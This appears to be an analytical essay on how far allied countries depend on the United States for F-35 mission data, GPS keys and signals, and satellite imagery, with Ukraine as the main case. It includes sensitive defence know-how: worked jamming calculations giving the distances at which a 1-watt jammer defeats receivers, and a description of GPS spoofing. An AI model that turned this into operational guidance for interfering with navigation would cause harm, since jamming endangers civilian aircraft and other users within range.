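Justin Bronk argued that countries relying on American targeting and munitions have bigger problems than the F-35, and he is probably right about the first days of a war. A country that lost American satellite links and intelligence would feel the effects almost immediately, while the fleet in the example has as many flyable jets after a month as at the start.

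Germany decided to buy the F-35 largely to carry American nuclear bombs. These stay in US custody until just before an approved use, so a European jet would not give Germany any more freedom to use them. The Aviationist quotes Bronk as saying that this role is "100% dependent on the U.S. whatever the aircraft", and he is right about this too.

The objection is weaker for a long war, and for a country defending its own airspace. A fighter on that mission can find targets using its own radar or radars on the ground, so it can do much of its work without American satellites, but it will still run out of parts. Munitions are also easier to stockpile than parts, because a country can buy missiles outright and store them, whereas the US government owns uninstalled F-35 parts.

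Bronk's argument helps in deciding what to replace first, because a country that bought a different fighter but still relied on American targeting and missiles would gain little independence. It applies only to countries that still have those other dependencies. If European governments build their own satellites and buy their own missiles, F-35 parts will make up a larger share of what they still need from Washington.

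## How F-35 mission data is made and who controls it

The F-35 recognises enemy radars by comparing their signals with a library in its mission data file, which a squadron loads onto its jets before they fly. People on the ground have to keep this library up to date, and a jet with an outdated one can be poorly prepared for war even if it has every part it needs. American policy requires F-35 customers to develop these files inside the United States, so Washington can withhold new ones without disabling the jets or cutting off spare parts.

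### From a radar signal to a route

Each type of radar can be recognised by the frequency, length and spacing of its pulses and by the regular pattern in which its beam sweeps past a target. The F-35's receivers measure these features, and its computers look for a match in the library. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entry describes a missile battery's radar as transmitting near 3 gigahertz with 1,000 microseconds between pulses. A jet that picks up pulses 998 microseconds apart at that frequency can identify the radar and warn the pilot. If the battery's crew changes the spacing to 700 microseconds, the jet still detects the signal but may display it as unknown or match it to a less dangerous radar.

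The full set of data files also directs how the jet's sensors search and provides the features they use to identify targets, according to the fiscal 2020 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. The US armed forces' own laboratory makes a separate set for each region where American jets might fight, so a squadron that moves from Europe to the Middle East needs different data, even if its old set is recent. The F-35 may warn its pilot of a threat faster than older jets do, but bad data can still make that warning wrong, a problem that SLDinfo's *Software Upgradeability and the F-35 Global Enterprise* (2019) describes as "rubbish in – rubbish out".

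Mission data also helps to choose the jet's route. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, whom TWZ quotes, explained that the file contains models of enemy radars, which let the aircraft follow the path where they are least likely to detect it. TWZ calls this path the "blue line". A stealth aircraft reflects more radar energy from some angles than from others, so the planning software has to account for each radar's location and power, and for which side of the jet would face it.

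An error in the file can put the route in the wrong place. Other things being equal, a radar's detection range against a given aircraft grows with the fourth root of the radar's power, so doubling the power extends the range by about 19%. If the file gives a radar a range of 50 km against the F-35, but a new mode has doubled the radar's power, the real range is about 59 km. A route along the edge of the 50 km circle would then run about 9 km inside the real range.

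### How a new radar mode gets into the file

Eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 12 American F-35s arrived in Germany to map air defences from NATO's side of the border. In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, said one jet failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian air defence system, although intelligence had already located it. Andrle thought the SA-20 might have been using a war reserve mode, settings that an army hides in peacetime so that nobody can record them. The jet flagged the unknown signal, and troops updated the data and loaded it back onto the aircraft. Andrle did not say how long this took.

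Justin Bronk described the work behind such an update in evidence to the House of Lords, recorded in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025). An aircraft or other collector has to record the new signal, and somebody has to notice it among terabytes of other recordings. Specialists then work out which radar produced it, where that radar is, and whether the signal is a decoy. Once they are sure, programmers add the new mode to the mission data so that the jet can warn its pilot and, ideally, jam the radar in a way suited to that signal.

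Engineers then test the file on the ground. *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* (Aronson) describes a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida where simulators feed imitation threats into the F-35's real electronic warfare equipment while engineers watch the cockpit display. A realistic test needs many imitation radars at once, and by 2020 each of the two test lines at the US forces' own laboratory had eight channels for high-quality signals, up from three. The F-35 programme office had recommended 16 to 20. After testing, specialists encrypt and package the file for the squadron.

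A full mission data release normally takes three months, according to NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024), a US Navy account of a file for Marine pilots aboard the carrier Abraham Lincoln. When the ship was ordered to the Middle East earlier than expected, the Navy team finished in six weeks. The file contained more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, but it arrived two weeks after the squadron did, so the pilots presumably started with an older one. Programmers can probably change a single entry faster.

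### The laboratories that serve foreign operators

Most foreign operators get their mission data files from the F-35 Partner Support Complex, a US Air Force unit at Eglin Air Force Base with three laboratories. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* gives the laboratories' staff numbers.

| Laboratory | Countries it serves | Foreign staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|---|
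| Australia, Canada and United Kingdom | Those three | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway and Italy | Those two | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| MDx | All other customers | None listed | 40 |

The supported countries pay the whole cost. US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States, and security rules reserve some jobs for American citizens. Britain and Australia supply two thirds of the staff in their laboratory but probably still cannot finish a file without Americans. Even so, they have the best access of any foreign customer. Bronk told the Lords that they can modify their files much more than Norway and Italy can.

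According to AIN's *UK-Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020), Britain and Australia split the cost of their laboratory equally and had been making files in temporary rooms at Eglin since June 2018. Canada pulled out while it reconsidered its fighter purchase, but King's *Canada raises flag, joins international reprogramming lab team* reports that two Canadian officers have since joined. Lockheed is due to finish a new production and test line at the laboratory by July 2027, under a contract worth up to $213.3 million, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*.

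Britain formally requires "freedom of action", the ability to use the F-35 whenever and wherever it chooses. The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) explains that this includes developing its own mission data, but finds that Britain still depends on the global programme for deliveries, sustainment and upgrades. The laboratory's location surely creates another dependence, because Washington could stop British work on new files by barring British staff from the base, although the files already on British jets would keep working.

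A laboratory at home would not free most countries from this dependence. Bronk argued that a smaller buyer such as Switzerland or Czechia could not record changes in Russian radars quickly enough to keep a laboratory supplied with data, and would do better to rely on the Americans. He is probably right, since programmers can only describe signals that someone has collected. Britain is in a stronger position because it has its own signals intelligence aircraft and experienced analysts.

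### Britain's request for its own laboratory

In March 2006 Lord Drayson, Britain's defence procurement minister, told Congress that he could not sign the next F-35 agreement without the information and technology needed for "operational sovereignty", according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. He meant the ability to upgrade, operate and maintain the jet without asking anyone else. The two governments reportedly settled the matter that August, and Britain signed.

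In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the F-35's source code to any of its partners. The Pentagon planned instead to develop and distribute software upgrades from an American facility, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eglin as Software Central?* named Eglin Air Force Base as a possible site. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* mentions reports that Washington was backtracking on a 2006 agreement.

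Those reports concern source code. Sweetman wrote on social media in March 2025 that Britain had also made a separate request for its own laboratory, which it formally renewed in 2006, and that it received a definite refusal in 2009. By his account, the Americans judged that their partners were already committed and would assume Washington would always act in good faith.

Source code would have let Britain change how the jet's software works, while a laboratory at home would have let it change the data the software uses. British staff at Eglin now make mission data even though Washington refused to release the code, so a country can make the data without having the code. The plan for an American facility fits Sweetman's account but does not confirm it. According to Studeri's blog post *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*, Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, then head of the programme, announced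 a compromise in October 2014 under which partners got reprogramming laboratories, but on American soil.

### When the data goes out of date

A jet that receives no new files can still take off, fly and fire its weapons, and it performs as well as before against radars that have not changed. But if a radar has changed since the last file, the pilot may get a wrong warning or none, and the jet may jam the wrong signal or follow a route that passes too close to the radar.

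The damage from losing updates therefore depends on how quickly the opponent changes its radars. Bronk told the Lords that Russia operates more than 40 types of military radar, which change weekly or monthly. In a simple model, a file correctly describes 40 types when updates stop, and each type then changes at random. If T is the average time between changes to a type that make its description wrong, the expected share of types the file still describes correctly after time t is e^(−t/T).

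| Average time between changes that defeat the file | Types still correct after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 38 of 40 | 36 | 33 |
| 1 year | 31 | 24 | 15 |
| 3 months | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 month | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is probably unrealistic. American files normally take three months to make, so at that rate they would be badly out of date on delivery. Most of the changes Bronk described are probably small enough for the library to tolerate or limited to some types of radar.

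The steady decline in the model may also be too optimistic, because an opponent can choose when to change. Russia could keep its war reserve modes hidden until a war began and then switch on many at once. It would have more reason to do so if it learned that a country had stopped receiving new files. A country that plans to fly close to modern Russian air defences has the most to lose. An air force that mainly escorts stray aircraft out of its own airspace, or faces an opponent with old radars, might use the same file for years.

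### Israel's exception and the partners' data filters

Israel has gone furthest towards escaping this dependence. It can install its own software on the F-35I, its version of the jet, and TWZ reports that it has a one-of-a-kind test aircraft. It can presumably develop and test some responses to a new radar at home. But the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists Israel among the countries that pay for the Partner Support Complex, so Israel seems to get help with mission data there too. The wing also makes no exception for Israel when it describes the ban on independent tests abroad, which is hard to reconcile with an Israeli test jet. Perhaps the ban covers the standard mission data but not the software that Israel adds.

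Other customers have won more control over the data they send to the United States. According to Pentagon documents that Insinna (2019) obtained for *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, at least two countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data unless Washington dealt with their concerns. They worried that ALIS, the jet's maintenance network, would show the US military and Lockheed when and where their F-35s were flying. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who led the programme, said that no partner had made such a threat to him. The Pentagon had nevertheless awarded Lockheed $26 million in August 2018 to develop a data filter, which some partners were using by mid-2019.

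A filter protects a customer's secrets, such as where its jets have been, but Washington can still withhold the next mission data file. A country that holds back its jets' recordings could also make the files worse, because analysts use those recordings to update the threat library.

### The Dutch "jailbreak" claim

In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman compared the F-35 to an iPhone while discussing what a country could do if American updates stopped. He introduced the idea with "If, despite everything, you still want to upgrade", as translated in TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*. He also said that an F-35 without updates was still a better aircraft than other fighters, according to TechSpot's *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be jailbroken* (2026). That is plausible soon after updates stop, but less so as the enemy's radars change.

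The Netherlands could use its own mission data only if the jet accepted it. The Americans encrypt the files, and the jet probably checks that they come from an approved source. The Dutch have the aircraft, so they could search its computers for a flaw in that check. But The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) argues that cryptography and the need for continued support strictly limit what a country could change.

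EurAsian Times' *F-35 Can Be "Jailbroken" Like iPhone If U.S. Withholds Software Upgrades* (2026) reports other objections. Dave DesRoches, a security analyst, pointed out that a faulty jailbreak could kill pilots. Shahryar Pasandideh, a defence analyst, asked where the Netherlands would then get its spare parts. Both objections are sound. The article also suggests that tampering might trigger a self-destruct mode, but gives no evidence.

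Washington might also refuse new files to a country that had altered its jets without permission. A jailbreak would therefore make sense only after a cut-off, although the Dutch would have to prepare it beforehand. Even mentioning the idea drew political criticism. The day after Tuinman's remark appeared, two opposition members of parliament asked in *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (Boon and Wilders, 2026) why he was publicly advocating a breach of the F-35 agreements.

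Even with a perfect jailbreak, the Dutch could not produce a new mission data file without recent recordings of Russian radars, specialists to analyse them and simulators to test the file. European countries could start building up all three without breaking any encryption.

### The jammers on Ukraine's F-16s

Ukraine's F-16s also depend on American reprogramming, but its European partners could probably replace this help more easily. In 2024 the US Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron prepared the electronic warfare systems on jets that Denmark and the Netherlands were giving to Ukraine. According to Aronson's *Dominate the spectrum*, the United States did not have this equipment in its inventory. The engineers relied on Danish and Norwegian data and took two weeks to understand the system. They then travelled to a partner country's laboratory, where they built and tested a mission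 data file with allied specialists.

The squadron planned to keep updating the systems using Ukraine's experience. Defense One (2024) noted that combat reports would be more useful than the feedback the squadron usually gets, which comes from foreign customers' training. Jammers that could adapt by themselves during a flight would need fewer of these updates, but TWZ's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine's F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats* calls that ability the "holy grail" of the field.

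It is not clear whether the pause in American aid and intelligence in March 2025 also stopped the squadron's work on the jammers. The jammers would have kept their last programming either way, so a short interruption would probably have done little harm. A long one could have made them less effective even if the squadron had kept working, because its programmers would have had fewer recordings of new Russian signals.

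Ukraine's partners might have been able to take over the programming, because Denmark and Norway already knew the equipment and a laboratory outside the United States had already tested a file for it. F-35 customers have no such laboratory, so in this respect the donated jets may depend less on Washington than the new ones their donors bought to replace them.

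## Who can deny satellite navigation, and how

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the purest case of control by a supplier state. The US Space Force runs the satellites, the American government decides who gets the encrypted military signals, and users of the open signal have no contract or account to cancel. By contrast, an air force that depends on Washington for mission data still deals with a company for much else. Washington can degrade the open GPS signal for everyone, withhold the keys to the military signals, or jam or fake the signals in one region. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can also jam or fake the open signal.

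### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its position. The signal takes about 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,200 km to a receiver directly below. If the receiver could measure this delay exactly, multiplying it by the speed of light would give the distance to the satellite.

Receivers have cheap clocks, however, and an error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The error is the same for all the satellites at any one moment, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown:

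measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

The true distance to each satellite depends on the receiver's three coordinates. The receiver's clock error is a fourth unknown, so solving for all four takes signals from four satellites.

GPS receivers don't transmit, so the Space Force cannot tell who is using the open signal or refuse individual users, as SpaceX can with Starlink terminals, which have to identify themselves. It also can't switch off the signal for one country alone. Each satellite covers about 38% of the Earth's surface, so turning off the signals from satellites above a war zone would also remove them for users thousands of kilometres away.

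### Degrading the open signal

Until 2000 the United States deliberately added errors to the open signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Military receivers with the right keys could remove the errors. The US government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that ending the practice would improve accuracy for civilians from within 100 metres to within 20. An error of 100 metres can ruin an attack on a bunker but hardly matters to a ship on the open sea.

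Selective Availability affected every civilian user in the world because the United States could not apply it to a single region, according to the official *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). Allies were exempt only if they had military receivers and keys. Users could also correct for it with broadcasts from ground stations, which measured the error at known locations. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, accurate to between 1 and 3 metres.

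President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. Measurements in *Data From the First Week* show the error disappearing at stations around the world within a minute or two, so the setting could be changed quickly. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said the military had shown that it could deny GPS in one region when national security required it. That ability was part of the reason the United States stopped degrading the signal worldwide.

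Six days after the September 11 attacks, the US government repeated that it did not intend to use Selective Availability again. In 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a government web page. The United States could still stop broadcasting the open signal altogether, but that would hurt its own airlines, phone networks and emergency services as well as those of other countries.

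### Withholding the keys

Since January 1994 the satellites have also broadcast encrypted military signals. A military receiver keeps its key in a tamper-resistant module and falls back to the open signal if it has no current key, according to Inside GNSS's *The Empty Field that Wasn’t* (2026). A force that lost its keys could still find its position, perhaps with little loss of accuracy if no enemy interfered, but its receivers would be easier to jam or deceive.

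For most of GPS's history, somebody had to plug a loading device into each receiver to give it new keys. The United States now also broadcasts new keys through the satellites. Each new key is encrypted with the current one, so a receiver that is switched off or has run out of valid keys must still be loaded by hand. Inside GNSS analysed 12.16 million recordings of an obscure field in the public signal and concluded that it had probably carried these keys for nearly 20 years. On 26 May 2011, soon after the key broadcasts became operational, all 31 working satellites switched to the same placeholder in that field within a few hours. *GPS As a Key Distribution Platform* (Schneier, 2026) credits the discovery to the security researcher Steven Murdoch.

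The broadcasts can serve some countries and skip others. *Over-the-Air Distribution (OTAD) Update*, a US Air Force briefing (Tyley, 2015), includes a sample weekly schedule with separate slots for an American key, a coalition key and the keys of two individual countries. Washington could drop one country's slot and refuse to supply its keys by hand without affecting anyone else, although if that country also held the coalition key, the other members would need a new one. Withholding keys is therefore the most selective of the three methods, and it does not affect civilians.

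Withholding new encryption keys takes longer to work than the other methods of denial. An older receiver can store up to six weekly keys, which last 42 days at most, according to a US Army manual reproduced in Integrated Publishing's *Crypto Key Entry Using an AN/CYZ-10 (Special ANCD)*. A fully loaded receiver could therefore keep working through a short diplomatic crisis. The period may differ for newer receivers, since some keys now last only a day.

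The United States also controls what some buyers may do with the equipment. DSCA's *LOA Note Regarding Authorized Release and Transfer of Global Positioning System Equipment* (2000), a memo from the Pentagon's arms sales agency, divided countries with access to the military signals into four groups. Countries in the most restricted group, all outside NATO, could not repair the security modules and had to return any they no longer wanted. They also needed written American consent to put the receivers in rockets or drones able to carry more than 500 kg beyond 300 km.

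In 2025 Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, announced an agreement that lets participating allies build and share military GPS equipment. But a receiver built in Europe would still need keys from the United States.

### The arithmetic of jamming

A GPS jammer drowns out the satellites by transmitting on the same frequency. It needs little power because the satellites are far away and their signal is weak when it arrives. The open signal reaches the ground at about −158.5 dBW (decibels relative to one watt), or roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Every 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten in power.

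Now put a 1-watt jammer 10 km from the receiver. One watt is 0 dBW. With nothing in the way, the signal loses

20 log₁₀(distance in km) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 32.44 dB

For 10 km and the open signal's frequency of 1575.42 MHz, this comes to 20 + 63.95 + 32.44, or about 116.4 dB. The jamming therefore arrives at −116.4 dBW, about 42 dB (16,000 times) stronger than the GPS signal.

A receiver can tolerate a lot of jamming because it searches for a known code, which it can pick out of much stronger noise. Börje Forssell and Trond Birger Olsen measured the limits of three civilian receivers for GPS World (2003), using a simulator and several kinds of jamming signal. Brown, Reynolds and colleagues (1999), in *Jammer and Interference Location System*, estimated a limit for receivers that had not yet found the satellites. The distances below come from applying the same formula to those results.

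| Receiver | Jamming signal | Fails when jamming is stronger by | Distance from a 1-watt jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the open signal (Brown and colleagues) | Not specified | 22 dB | 101 km |
| General-purpose module (GPS World) | Frequency-modulated | 36 dB | 20 km |
| Machine control (GPS World) | Frequency-modulated | 40.5 dB | 12 km |
| Narrow-correlator (GPS World) | Frequency-modulated | 47 dB | 6 km |
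| Machine control (GPS World) | Noise | 48.5 dB | 5 km |
| General-purpose module (GPS World) | Noise | 53 dB | 3 km |
| Narrow-correlator (GPS World) | Noise | 53.5 dB | 3 km |

At 10 km, a 1-watt jammer could stop two of the three receivers with a frequency-modulated signal but none with plain noise. The noise result may be the better guide to how a modern military receiver would perform, because adaptive filters can remove narrow jamming signals but have trouble with wide ones, as Brown and colleagues point out.

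Jamming must also become much weaker than the level that made a receiver fail before the receiver recovers. Under frequency-modulated jamming, the general-purpose module lost full navigation at 36 dB and regained it only when the jamming fell to 16 dB. In the example, it would lose its position 20 km from the jammer and have to move about 200 km away to recover it. When the jamming signal swept across frequencies, two of the three receivers did not recover during the test.

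These distances assume a clear line of sight, which aircraft often have and soldiers rarely do. Brown and colleagues calculated that a 4-watt jammer could degrade an airborne receiver's operation up to 145 km away, but would affect receivers on the ground only within a few kilometres.

### Who else a jammer hurts

Jamming affects everyone in range who uses the same signal. In December 1997, American military tests near New York caused several civilian aircraft to lose GPS while approaching Newark airport. Jamming can also affect the forces doing it, because older military receivers use the open signal to help find the encrypted one. The National Academies therefore advised American troops to lock on to the encrypted signal before entering a jammed area.

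The newer military signal, M-code, largely removes this problem for forces that have it. It uses different parts of the frequency band from the open signal, so the United States can jam the open signal and keep using M-code. FlightGlobal reported this plan when the Pentagon was developing M-code, along with a promise to preserve civilian use outside the war zone. A policy directive from the White House (2021) still calls for protecting allied access to GPS and denying it to adversaries.

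Withholding keys and jamming work best together. A country without keys still has the open signal, and jamming that signal leaves it with no GPS, while allies with M-code receivers and keys can carry on. Civilians in the area and allies without the new equipment would also lose service. Equipping forces with M-code has been slow. Louie's *SMC equips military GPS capability to Allies* reports that the United States began lending allies test receivers in 2021, but GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2021) found that even the American military was years away from using M-code widely.

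Spoofing means broadcasting false GPS signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. The format of the open signal is public, so anyone can imitate it, whereas imitating the encrypted signals requires their keys. Spoofing gives an attacker more control than jamming does, because a drone whose receiver places it 5 km west of its true position may correct its course to the east. But the attacker can only push the drone off its route, not order it to fire, and a drone with other sensors may detect that their readings conflict with the GPS position.

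### What jamming did to guided weapons in Ukraine

Russia does not control GPS, but its jamming defeated some American weapons. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post in 2024 show that more than half of Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets early in 2023, but fewer than 10% did within months. The Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reports that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, based on nearly 3,000 shells.

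In a statement to Congress quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute described a much faster collapse, with the rate falling from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The slower decline has better evidence, but the final figure is uncertain in every account because crews fired far fewer shells later and observers did not see many of them land.

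Other weapons did better:

- JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, arrived in February 2023 and began missing within weeks, by anything from 20 metres to 1.2 km. American suppliers delivered an improved version in May. Hit rates fell again to a low in July, but the rate was above 60% for much of the year.
- HIMARS rockets could miss by 15 metres or more. One senior official called them "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war, although Kyiv still considered them effective overall.
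- Nearly 90% of GBU-39 small-diameter bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. The assessments credited the bomb's small size, but that would help it escape air defences and does not explain why it resisted jamming.

Jamming also increased Ukraine's dependence on its suppliers. Ukraine could not rewrite the guidance software of an American bomb, so it had to report the failures and wait for a fix. The JDAM fix came within about three months. Ukrainian officials said they got no response about the Excalibur shells and that Washington later stopped sending them. A Pentagon official replied that solutions had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. A supplier that wanted to weaken Ukraine's weapons could have done so by delaying fixes.

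### Navigating without satellites

Jamming cannot affect the inertial sensors that most guided weapons fall back on, but small sensor errors quickly add up to large position errors. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t² metres. That is 4.5 metres after 30 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 450 metres after five minutes. A shell or bomb that loses GPS just before impact may therefore still hit, but a drone that loses it an hour from its target needs another way to correct its position.

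Cameras and terrain sensors can correct a weapon's navigation without satellite signals. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile compares the ground below with a stored map, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that jamming affected it less than weapons that relied only on GPS. This method works poorly over water or where the map is out of date. By 2025, some Ukrainian drones could use a camera to lock on to a target and fly the last part of the route without a radio link or GPS.

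A human pilot watching live video can also steer by landmarks. Ukraine's long-range drone crews were still doing this over Starshield in 2026, which made them dependent on communications satellites instead of navigation satellites.

Better antennas make GPS harder to jam. An array of several small antennas can combine their signals to cancel nearly everything arriving from the jammer's direction. If this weakens the jamming by 20 dB, the jammer's range shrinks to a tenth, and the enemy needs 100 times the power to restore it. Russia was fitting such arrays to its attack drones and glide bombs by 2025. An enemy can respond by placing several jammers in different directions, because an array can block only a limited number of them.

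*The Global Positioning System for Military Users* (2011), a US Congressional Budget Office report, concluded that improving receivers would cost less than launching satellites with stronger signals and would help almost a decade sooner. The war in Ukraine supports improving receivers, but the assessments of Ukraine's weapons end in April 2024, so they can't show how much accuracy newer antennas and cameras have since restored. Antennas and cameras help with different parts of the flight, and a cheap artillery shell has less room for them than a cruise missile.

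### The Kargil claim

In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. According to a popular story, India asked the United States for GPS data for the area, Washington refused, and India therefore built its own navigation satellites.

The story was circulating by April 2014, just after India launched the second of these satellites. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* attributes it to a 5 April article in The Times of India, which said that the United States had reportedly denied India "vital satellite information". *Kargil war mother of GPS* (2014), a Brown Pundits blog post from the same month, gives the more specific version about GPS data. Neither cites a document or names an official who made or received the request. When a reader asked an Indian defence institute about the claim,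 its analyst Ajey Lele (2016) replied that no official information about a refusal was publicly available, only a few media references.

The claim that Washington cut off GPS over Kargil is almost certainly false. The airpower analyst Ben Lambeth, in *Air War at the Top of the World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012), describes Indian MiG-21 pilots bombing at night with stopwatches and GPS receivers. He also attributes much of the Indian air force's improvement during the war to GPS-aided bombing from safer heights. Selective Availability made the pilots' GPS less accurate, but it did the same for civilian users everywhere else.

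Something other than the open GPS signal may have been refused. Nobody needs to ask for that signal, so a request for "GPS data" makes little sense unless it meant military receivers and keys, or perhaps maps or satellite images. C3S, a think tank in Chennai, writes that the data would have revealed Pakistani troops and their movements. Satellite images could do that, but GPS could not, because a receiver only uses it to find its own position. The story may have begun with a refused request for images that later writers mistook for a request for navigation data, though no public record confirms this either.

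### Rival systems

India approved its own satellite navigation system in 2006, seven years after the Kargil war. Whatever happened in that war, Indian officials wanted protection against being refused service. C3S quotes S. Ramakrishnan, who directed one of the country's main space centres, as saying that "some countries can deny you the service in times of conflict". The system, now called NavIC, covers India and the area up to 1,500 km around it. The original budget was $210 million, but The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network* reports that the cost had reached $527.9 million by 2014.

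A small regional system has little margin for failures. NavIC was designed with seven satellites and needs at least four, according to The Space Review. A replacement satellite launched in January 2025 failed to reach its planned orbit.

CAPS (2021), an Indian institute for air power studies, argues that America's ability to degrade or deny GPS also led the Soviet Union, the European Union and China to build their own systems. The argument is weakest for the Soviet Union, which would hardly have relied on an American military system during the Cold War anyway. It is stronger for Europe, whose governments were American allies and could have kept using GPS for free. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) describes an online theory that Clinton ended Selective Availability to undercut the planned European system, Galileo, which Europe still went on to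 build.

Galileo includes the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments and the users they authorise, such as police and armed forces. European authorities control access to it, so the United States cannot withhold the keys. China completed the global version of its BeiDou system in 2020 and also reserves some signals for authorised users. A country without its own satellites can depend less on any one system by using several, but it still needs an operator's permission to use an encrypted service.

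Using several navigation systems gives much less protection against jamming. Galileo's main open signal and BeiDou's newer one are centred on 1575.42 MHz, the same frequency as the open GPS signal, so one jammer can block all three.

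## Satellite imagery and intelligence cut off during wars

Unlike a GPS signal, which a receiver picks up without an account, a satellite picture reaches a soldier only after somebody has ordered it, downloaded it and let the soldier log in to see it, and somebody can refuse at each step. In March 2025 a US government agency shut Ukraine out of a portal for commercial satellite pictures, while the company that took them kept operating normally. In October 2026 American officials threatened to withhold warnings of incoming ballistic missiles, which Ukraine needs more urgently than pictures.

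### From an order to a picture

A Ukrainian analyst who wants to count the bombers at a Russian air base first searches an imagery company's archive for a recent picture. If there isn't one, the analyst orders a new picture, a request the industry calls tasking. The order gives the coordinates, dates and acceptable cloud cover. The company's software then ranks it against other orders, and customers who pay for priority, often governments, go first.

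An imaging satellite 500 km up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so the satellite may not get a good view of the base again for a day or more. The company sends instructions through a ground station. The satellite points at the base, takes the picture and usually stores the image until it can transmit to a station. Computers on the ground correct distortions, attach coordinates and add the picture to the archive, where the analyst can open it.

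| Who acts | What they can stop | Who loses the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The company | An order, a picture's release to the archive, or an account | One customer or all of them |
| The regulator | Imaging of an area, or release of the pictures | Customers of every company under the order |
| A government customer | Logins to its own portal | The users it had invited |

A company can also delay releasing images, which is easy to overlook because the customer's account still works and new images still appear in the archive.

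### Shutter control

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to run private imaging satellites. Many licences let the government temporarily restrict imaging for national security or foreign policy reasons. The regulations call this a limited-operations directive, but most people call it shutter control. The nickname is slightly misleading, because the government can let a satellite take a picture but forbid the company to release it.

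Rules adopted in 2020 exempt satellites from the directives if their pictures are much the same as those available from companies outside American licensing. Blocking an American company would achieve little if its customers could buy equivalent pictures from a French or Chinese company. The directives therefore matter most for satellites that are better than their foreign competitors.

The US government has often preferred other methods. When it attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, it paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial imaging satellite. The purchase kept the pictures from the Taliban and from newspapers, which had no government order to challenge in court. A US law passed in 1996 gives Israel more lasting protection by barring American companies from selling pictures of it that are sharper than those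 commonly available from foreign companies. Regulators set the limit at 2 metres per pixel, then lowered it to 40 centimetres in 2020.

Shutter control restricts imagery of a place, so it can affect customers who have nothing to do with the conflict, and it requires legal power over the company. Closing an account cuts off a user's access to imagery of the whole world and requires only the right to decide who may log in, but the user may still be able to get the pictures from someone else.

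### Ukraine's loss of Maxar pictures in March 2025

The United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, three days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued in front of reporters at the White House. On 5 March John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. Two days later the American imagery company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery.

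The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, runs this portal to distribute commercial pictures that the government has bought. The agency said it had suspended Ukraine's access in line with the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. Maxar, which has since renamed its imagery business Vantor, said that each customer decides how to share the data it buys. Because the government was withdrawing access to pictures it had bought, it did not need shutter control. The suspension did not stop other Maxar customers from buying pictures of Ukraine.

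The wider pause lasted about a week. Washington agreed to resume sharing on 11 March, after Ukrainian negotiators in Jeddah accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and access to the portal returned soon afterwards. Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) treats the episode as proof that the United States can suspend sharing during a diplomatic confrontation. The pause may have pushed Kyiv to accept the ceasefire, though Kyiv also wanted military aid restored.

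Ukrainian and Western officials told Time magazine during the pause that Ukraine could no longer detect Russian bombers as they took off inside Russia, which left less time to warn civilians. They also said the pause was doing the most damage in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops were trying to hold captured territory. One officer blamed it for hundreds of deaths, an estimate that can't be checked from public information. Russia retook the Kursk town of Sudzha that same week, but Ukraine might well have lost it anyway, because Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks.

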